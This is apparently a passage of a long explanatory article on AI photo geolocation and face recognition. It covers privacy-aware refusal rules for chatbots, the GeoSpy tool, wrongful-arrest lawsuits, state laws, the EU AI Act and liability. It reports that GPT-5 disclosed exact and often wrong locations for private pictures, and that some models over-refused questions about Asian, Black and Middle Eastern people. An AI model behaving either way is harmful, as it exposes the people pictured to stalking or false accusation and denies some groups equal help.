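Models were less careful in longer conversations, where GPT-5 gave an exact location for 91.8% of the pictures that did not seem meant to share a location. It placed only 31.4% of all the pictures within 1 km of the right spot, so most of its exact answers were probably wrong. Refusing would have protected the people in the pictures and the people living at the places GPT-5 wrongly named.

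The annotators applied guidelines that the researchers had written, based partly on privacy law. Two people who separately labelled a sample agreed well (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so people can apply the guidelines consistently, but the public might prefer different ones. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Newer models still rarely declined to locate a photograph in Bellingcat's October 2026 test, though that test wasn't about privacy.

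Telling a model to respect privacy is not enough. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a fixed privacy instruction. All four gave fewer answers that were too precise but more that were too vague.

| Method | Too precise | Too vague | As annotators expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 40.7% | 20.6% | 38.7% |
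| Fixed privacy instruction | 23.9% | 40.7% | 35.4% |
| Steering | 28.0% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| Extra training | 12.3% | 27.2% | 60.5% |

Steering is the researchers' own method. Just before the model starts its answer, software measures the model's internal activity and uses it to place the request on a scale from "reveal nothing" to "give the exact place", which two cut-offs divide into three levels. As the model writes, the software nudges its activity towards less detail at the lowest level and more detail at the highest, and leaves it unchanged at the middle level.

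The method works because the model's internal activity reflects what is appropriate better than its answers do. A simple readout of that activity picked the right level for 58.4% of the pictures, compared with 38.7% for the answers. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level 66.6% of the time when it had guidelines and a list of options, but 47.5% when it answered freely. Much of the problem is therefore that models' answers don't reflect judgements the models can already make. Even so, the best method in the table was wrong for about four pictures in ten.

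### Five rules and three requests

Suppose three people each send a chatbot a picture. A woman asks which beach her holiday photograph shows. A man asks who a stranger outside a house is and where she lives. A journalist asks where somebody filmed a scene from a war. The table shows what would happen under each of five possible rules if the chatbot knew the answers.

| Rule | Holiday photograph | Stranger outside a house | War footage |
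|---|---|---|---|
| Never name a face | Names the beach | Gives no name, but perhaps the street | Gives the street |
| Give only coarse locations | Names the city | Gives the city, and perhaps a name | Gives the city |
| Decide by context | Names the beach | Declines | May decline |
| Serve only vetted users | Declines | Answers a police officer | Answers an approved newsroom |
| Allow whatever is public | Names the beach | Gives a name and address | Gives the street |

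A ban on naming people from their faces is simple, and it would prevent a chatbot from making the kind of false match that has led to wrongful arrests. But it wouldn't stop a violent ex-partner who already knows a woman's name and is looking for her street. It would also stop the chatbot from telling a blind user which politician is on a stage. The chatbot could still identify some people by reading captions and name badges, which doesn't involve comparing faces.

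In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how to enforce a limit on location detail. They collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where pictures were taken, and labelled how much each reply revealed. They then tested whether other models could detect when a conversation had revealed too much. Models given only written instructions did about as well as specially trained ones for countries and cities, but detecting that a reply had named a particular building or restaurant seemed to require special training.

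In that system, an administrator sets one limit for every picture. This could suit a company with its own clear rules. But a city-level limit for the general public would make the tool nearly useless to the journalist, who may need to show which street was hit. It would also protect people unequally, because naming a village of 300 people reveals far more than naming a city of 3 million.

Yang and colleagues want the limit to depend on the picture instead. They draw on contextual integrity, philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Someone who shares a snapshot with friends hasn't agreed to let strangers work out where they live. This rule handles the first two requests well, but the third is harder. Their guidelines favour abstaining for politically sensitive events, which would probably include much war footage.

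The same picture could come from a journalist checking a caption or a soldier hunting for the person who filmed it. Chen and colleagues hold that the level of detail in the answer should depend on the picture, not on how the user words the request. That is a sensible precaution, since anybody can claim to be a journalist, but real journalists will sometimes get a refusal they don't deserve.

Refusing to repeat a single fact from a public page hides nothing, because a determined user can find the same page with a search engine. This argument for allowing whatever is public is much less convincing when a tool gathers scattered records in seconds for someone who would never have spent a weekend looking. It also doesn't cover a wrong link, which was never public. A people-search site may correctly list a woman's address, but it does not identify her as the person in the photograph. If a chatbot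 wrongly makes that connection, it creates a false accusation out of accurate records.

### GeoSpy and the limits of vetting

GeoSpy, made by the Boston company Graylark Technologies, uses details such as soil, plants and architecture to estimate where a photograph was taken. Members of the public used it for months, and some asked for help stalking particular women, according to 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate*. The founder pushed back strongly against these requests, and the company closed the tool to the public after 404 Media contacted him for comment. Malwarebytes' *AI tool GeoSpy analyzes images and identifies locations in seconds* reported the closure on 21 January 2025.

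Closing access was a reasonable response to would-be stalkers, since the founder's objections relied on people revealing what they wanted, which a careful stalker would not do. But it also shut out holidaymakers, as well as journalists and rescue volunteers without approved accounts.

404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reports that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department have since bought access to GeoSpy. In an email, the sheriff's office described early tests as promising for "developing investigative leads".

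Vetting can establish who a user is and perhaps what they want, but not how carefully they will treat an answer. The officers responsible for the known wrongful arrests would have passed almost any vetting. Police may even need a stricter tool than the public does, because they can get a warrant and use force against someone the tool has misidentified.

Malwarebytes says GeoSpy can narrow a search to a few square miles if it can't find the street. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, three square miles would contain about 39,000 people. If the police already suspect someone who lives there, they may take the result as confirmation, although it fits all the other residents about as well.

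In 2024 Microsoft barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI Service to identify faces, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. The ban prevents wrongful arrests based on that service, but police can still buy face recognition elsewhere.

Better vetting would set conditions on each search as well as each account. The user would record a case number and a reason, and the company or an outside auditor would check a sample of searches against what happened next. An agency that kept acting on answers it hadn't checked would lose access. This wouldn't prevent the first mistake, but it would make the same mistake harder to repeat for years.

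### What refusal costs

Refusals also hurt people who have good reasons to ask. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists search and rescue, urban planning and environmental monitoring among the uses of image geolocation. Grainge and colleagues add disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. Privacy International is mainly concerned with the risks, but accepts that the technology may help investigative journalists. If a lost hiker sends a photograph of a ridge, a rescue team needs the most precise answer it can get. The hiker has presumably consented too, so a rule based only on whether a face is visible would get this case wrong.

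Some of these benefits are smaller than they seem because the tools often fail. In Qian and colleagues' test, the best model scored 56.32% overall, and models did up to 42.7% better on pictures from mainly European and American videos than on pictures from Chinese videos. Legitimate users lose little from a refusal if the answer would have been wrong, but they will lose more as accuracy improves.

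Refusing too often can be unfair as well as inconvenient. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six models refused to answer questions about people in pictures. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. A blind user who relied on either model would get fewer descriptions of some groups than of others. Both are small, older models, so these figures are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots, but they are a reason for developers to check whether a refusal rule leads to more refusals for some groups than for others.

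Users who get a refusal can also switch to a less careful tool. A user whom ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude refused in December 2025 could have asked Grok for the same address. If everybody switched, the refusals would protect nobody and would send users to the tool with the weakest safeguards.

Because people can turn to another tool after a refusal, there is a good argument for common rules, but one company's refusal still helps. An angry person who has to find another tool has time to calm down, and some people won't bother. The company also avoids adding wrong answers of its own. If 100 people ask for a stranger's name and 60 go elsewhere after a refusal, 40 fewer names are in circulation. The share of people who switch is unknown, and it probably differs between the idly curious and the obsessed.

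### What a workable rule would specify

Whether a tool refuses should depend first on who or what it is asked to identify or locate. Private people, children and homes need the strictest protection. A tool shouldn't name a private person from their face or give anyone's home address to a stranger. It can identify a public figure in a public role, preferably from a caption or other non-facial source, since private people sometimes look like famous ones. Locating a landmark or an empty beach usually puts no one at risk.

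The precision of an answer should depend on how many people it could point to. Suppose a developer decides that an answer about a sensitive picture must cover an area with at least 100,000 residents. At 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of about 2.5 km is large enough. In countryside with 50 residents per square kilometre, the radius would have to be about 25 km. The limit should also apply to the whole conversation, because several answers that are harmless on their own can together reveal an address.

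A user's stated purpose should more readily justify refusing a request than granting it. If a user writes that they want to confront somebody, the tool should refuse. If they write that they are a journalist, the tool shouldn't, on that claim alone, provide anything that would be dangerous if the claim were false. Newsrooms and rescue services could get more precise answers through verified accounts, with each search logged.

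An AI tool should never name someone based on resemblance alone. OpenAI tells its models to cite sources for personal data when possible, which helps users check a record. But a citation shows only that the record exists, not that it belongs to the person in the picture. The tool should therefore also require a source that connects the person to the record, such as the photographer's original caption.

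A tool that refuses to name someone should say that it is refusing, not pretend that it doesn't know. It should also decide whether to refuse before it searches. If it refused only after finding a match and otherwise answered "unknown", a stalker could infer from a refusal that the tool had found a match.

A good refusal also offers another way to reach a legitimate goal. Someone who has found a phone can hand it in to the police, and someone who thinks they recognise a murderer can send the police the original, unenhanced picture. For a journalist trying to locate war footage, the tool could name the likely region and one or two alternatives, suggest tracing the first person to publish the footage, and list visible features of public places to compare with satellite images. This takes more work than starting from coordinates, but the journalist would have to do most of it before publishing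 anyway.

Developers should then measure both kinds of mistake and publish them together, since a tool that refused every request would never reveal too much.

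## What the law requires before police act on a match

A refusal rule can determine whether a tool gives a name, but what police may do with that name depends mainly on the law of arrest.

In the United States, police may arrest someone only if they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. This requires more than mere suspicion but much less than the proof needed to convict at trial, and the Supreme Court has declined to define it as a percentage.

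An officer who arrests the wrong person can also invoke qualified immunity, which blocks a claim for damages unless the officer violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts, and there may not be one for a new technology.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed he hadn't been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio accuses Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of relying solely on face recognition to identify him. He is suing Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

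In November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, unless the officer misled the judge, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, about something that mattered to the decision. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio.

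Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law, but Meredith denied him immunity at this stage. The principle that a match is only a lead was not new to Kentucky police. According to the complaint, Florence's own policy treated matches this way. A template policy published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), which cites the state's face recognition statute, says that a search "does not by itself establish probable cause".

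The ruling only lets the case continue. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so nobody has yet proved that Kilmer relied on the match alone. He can claim immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, and other trial judges don't have to follow Meredith's reasoning.

### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit detective failed in August 2025. The police had a face match, and the victim had also picked out her photograph.

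In January 2023 a man reported that he had given a lift to a woman he didn't know, and that an associate of hers had then taken his car at gunpoint. A petrol station camera filmed a woman returning his stolen phone. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a face search returned 73 candidates for a still from the footage in which a hat hid the woman's forehead and eyebrows. An investigator chose Woodruff from these, a colleague reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The court found no evidence of how the investigator had chosen her.

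The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a lineup that included an eight-year-old mugshot of her. Officers arrested Woodruff at home on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, and the detective who had requested the warrant realised on seeing her that Woodruff couldn't be the woman in the footage. But the detective believed she couldn't disregard a valid warrant, and she couldn't reach the prosecutor that day. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. The charges against her remained in place for another 19 days.

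Judge Judith Levy called Woodruff's arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for the detective, because a court reviewing a warrant looks only at what the officer wrote in the application. Woodruff's lawyer argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have revealed that she was pregnant. Levy answered that the lawyer had cited no applicable law requiring a detective to investigate further when the detective knew of no evidence that cleared the suspect.

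The detective knew that Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm but hadn't seen one in the footage. Levy reasoned that the tattoo might have been small, faded or out of view. She wrote that leaving this discrepancy out of the application may have been negligent, but that the law requires a deliberate or reckless omission. There was also no sign that the detective knew how old the mugshot was, since a colleague had put the lineup together.

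These rules give a detective a reason not to look for evidence that might clear a suspect. Robert Dillon may have a stronger claim than Woodruff did because the *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the investigator left the licence plate search and other facts in Dillon's favour out of the application. If a court finds that the investigator did so deliberately or recklessly, it will add those facts to the application and ask whether probable cause remains. An investigator who had never run the plate search would have had one fewer fact to disclose.

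Levy also didn't decide the major question of whether the face search tainted the lineup. The ACLU had argued that it did, but Woodruff's lawyer told the court that she wasn't adopting that argument, so Levy couldn't rule on it. Levy suggested in a footnote that the detective would probably have had immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her against relying on a face search in this way.

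Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* described the appeal as under way.

The Kentucky ruling might weaken the immunity defence in later cases. Michigan and Kentucky belong to the same federal appeals circuit, and a precedent quoted in Levy's footnote lets its judges consider decisions by courts within the circuit when deciding whether a right is clearly established. The ruling can't help Woodruff, because it came more than three years after her arrest. It would also be less help to someone a witness had picked out.

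### When a lineup counts as corroboration

A judge could accept both rulings. Under Meredith's reasoning, police can't arrest someone on a match alone, but Woodruff's case shows that a detective may need to add very little. In the earlier example, a lineup built from a face search raised the probability of guilt only from 50% to 60%. A rule against relying "solely" on a match would still allow an arrest on that evidence.

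A better rule would require independent evidence, but that isn't quite enough either, because some of it fits a great many innocent people. Suppose that police have 100 leads from face searches and half of them are right. If officers count living in the same county as corroboration, all 50 of the right people might pass, along with 30 of the wrong ones. The share of right people among those who pass is then

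50 ÷ (50 + 30) ≈ 63%.

If police instead require a payment record or phone data that only 2 of the 50 wrong people would match by chance, the share rises to

50 ÷ (50 + 2) ≈ 96%.

Detroit police had a promising lead of the second kind. The day before the lineup, they arrested a man driving the stolen car and showed him a picture of the woman. He recognised her, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. Checking his friends list might have identified her, or at least shown whether Woodruff was on it.

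### The Cleveland warrant

Judges can ask for corroboration only if they know the case began with a match. In January 2025 a judge in Cleveland, Ohio, threw out the evidence from a search of a murder suspect's home. Police had identified the man using Clearview AI, which compares faces with photographs collected from the internet, but they didn't mention the face search when they applied for the warrant.

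According to the ACLU's brief in the case, the detective said only, in a sworn statement, that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies. The search had returned photographs of several people, and each page of results carried a notice that these were leads for police to verify.

The man may well be the right suspect. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that officers found a gun they say was the murder weapon. Prosecutors have appealed. Excluding evidence can help a guilty defendant, and it does nothing for an innocent person whose home police searched without finding anything. But the risk of losing a murder case gives prosecutors a strong reason to make detectives disclose their face searches.

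The defence learned of the search only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed it. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about its use.

### Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams goes further than either ruling, because it deals with lineups directly. Besides paying him $300,000, the city agreed to these terms:

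- Police can't arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a lineup that directly follows one.
- They can't put someone in a lineup because of a face search alone. They need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

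Under these terms, the police shouldn't have shown Woodruff's photograph to the victim. The petrol station footage was evidence against the woman in it, but only the face search connected her to Woodruff.

A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. That makes it much stronger than the internal policies in Florence and Jacksonville Beach, since an officer who breaks a department's own rule hasn't necessarily broken the law. The audit could also uncover unreported wrongful arrests, although it covers only cases in which a face search helped police obtain a warrant.

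The settlement binds only one city, so an officer in a neighbouring suburb can still build a lineup from a face search unless state law or the suburb's own policy forbids it.

### What state laws ask for

Congress has passed no general law on police face searches, so the rules vary by state. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) distinguishes laws that require probable cause from laws that limit searches to serious crimes. The table lists the main requirements of seven state laws as originally passed.

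| State and year | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Washington, 2020 | A match alone isn't probable cause. Police must tell defendants before trial, publish reports and usually get a warrant for live or continuous tracking. |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Police need a court order for most searches. |
| Maine, 2021 | Police need probable cause that the unknown person committed a serious crime before they search, and other evidence before they arrest. |
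| Alabama, 2022 | A match can't be the only basis for probable cause or an arrest. |
| Virginia, 2022 | Police can't use a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause. |
| Montana, 2023 | Police need a warrant for most searches. |
| Maryland, 2024 | Police need independently obtained evidence as well as a match. They must tell defendants, carry out annual audits and search only for listed crimes. |

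Maryland's law comes closest to preventing police from using a lineup built from a match to corroborate that match, because a defence lawyer can argue that such a lineup isn't "independently obtained". Alabama's wording doesn't rule out this use of a lineup.

Virginia's approach of keeping the match out of the application stops a judge from giving it too much weight, but it could backfire by hiding that the witness chose from a lineup that software had helped to build. In Cleveland, the prosecution lost its evidence because the same fact was left out. Virginia also required software to find at least 98% of the people it searched for in a relevant NIST test, but a product can pass that test and still return the wrong person whenever the culprit isn't in the gallery.

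Requiring a warrant for the search itself mainly protects privacy. Jones favours such warrants, and Luckett (2025) examines how the Supreme Court's earlier decisions on new technology might limit face searches. A judge reviewing a warrant application can reject trivial cases or bad photographs, but can't know whether the software will return the right person.

ID Tech reported in November 2026 that a New Jersey legislative committee had advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a state appeals court had already ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the face search that helped police identify him. Such details could include the other candidates and the software's error rates, which a defence expert needs to challenge a match.

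### The EU's two-person check

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human review that most US laws do not. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as using a face captured from a distance to find a person in a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

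"Separately" is the most important word in that rule. Suppose that one reviewer accepts a lookalike 30% of the time. If a second reviewer works independently and is equally good, both will accept it

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the time. If the second reviewer knows the first one's answer and agrees with 80% of the wrong matches, the figure is

0.3 × 0.8 = 24%.

Three people in Detroit approved the match to Woodruff, but the second and third were checking a choice that somebody had already made.

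The two-person check isn't required for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt the police, whose mistakes can put people in jail, while still requiring the check of private operators.

Under Article 26(10), which covers police searches of recorded images, police can't take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need approval from a judge or an independent authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need that approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Most of the known American wrongful arrests began with a search of that kind, so the approval rule would probably not have applied to them.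 The ban on relying "solely" on the output would have applied, but a lineup might satisfy it, as in the United States.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system until as late as 2 December 2027. Other parts of the Act have applied since 2 February 2025, including a ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV, and strict limits on live face recognition by police in public places. The rules on live recognition also forbid decisions with harmful legal effects that are based solely on a match.

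### The UK's reliance on general law

In December 2025 the UK government opened a consultation on a law to govern police face recognition. At the time, no Act of Parliament dealt specifically with the technology, and forces relied on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and their own policies. In April 2026 the High Court ruled in favour of the Metropolitan Police in a case about one of those policies.

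The ordinary law of arrest still applies when police act on a match. In England and Wales, an officer arresting without a warrant needs reasonable grounds to suspect the person and to believe that the arrest is necessary. The second condition could be a useful safeguard, because police may find it hard to justify immediately arresting a suspect who has a known address and agrees to answer questions, as Dillon did in Florida. The arrest test has no rules on independent evidence or on telling defendants about searches, but a new law could add them.

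### Who pays for a wrongful arrest

American victims usually begin by suing the officer, who may have immunity. If they win, the officer seldom pays. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, studied police departments across the United States and found in 2014 that governments paid 99.98% of the money recovered in civil rights cases against police. Immunity therefore mostly saves money for cities by denying compensation to people who were wrongly arrested.

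A city has no qualified immunity, but it isn't liable merely because it employed the officer. The victim must show that a policy, a custom or a serious failure of training caused the violation. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, writes that the city's liability in Jason Killinger's suit over his arrest at a Reno casino depends on training. The amended complaint, quoted by Biometric Update, says the officer testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none. If accurate, his statement that he had made possibly hundreds of similar arrests could help Killinger show a custom.

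Woodruff and Detroit agreed in November 2024 to remove the city from her case, so it was no longer a defendant when Levy ruled. The city later made a settlement offer, but it did not lead to a settlement. Prosecutors and judges are generally immune from damages for their decisions to charge people and sign warrants. Each approval from a prosecutor or judge can therefore make the officer's decision look more reasonable without giving the victim anyone else to sue successfully.

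The amounts matter because they affect how much checking a city has reason to do. Suppose that a proper check of a lead takes two hours of a detective's time and costs $120. If every wrongful arrest cost the city $300,000, as Williams's did, the check would pay for itself by preventing one such arrest in every

300,000 ÷ 120 = 2,500

leads. If only one victim in three recovered anything, the average cost would fall to $100,000, and the check would have to prevent one in about 830. The harm to the people arrested would be the same.

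Police in England and Wales have no equivalent of qualified immunity. If someone sues for false imprisonment, the police must justify the arrest, and the chief constable is liable for the officer's mistake. The claim can still fail if the officer had a reasonable suspicion, even when the person arrested was innocent.

Vendors are the least exposed to liability. Dillon's suit, for example, doesn't name the company that made the software. A victim could sue a vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product, but the vendor would cite its terms. Clearview describes its results as "indicative" and says nobody should use its system alone to establish identity. The company can argue that a detective who made an arrest without checking the match misused the product.

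Those terms can also help the person arrested. A detective who has read on every page that a result is only a lead can't easily claim to have made an innocent mistake by presenting it to a judge as an identification. The ACLU made this argument in the Cleveland case. The warning is evidence of recklessness, but it doesn't defeat immunity by itself, because a company's terms can't clearly establish a constitutional right.

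Europe's new product liability rules are unlikely to change the vendors' position much. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they compensate for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not for detention itself. Police forces could do more by writing contracts that require a vendor to share the cost of a settlement if its product showed a misleading score or left out the other candidates.
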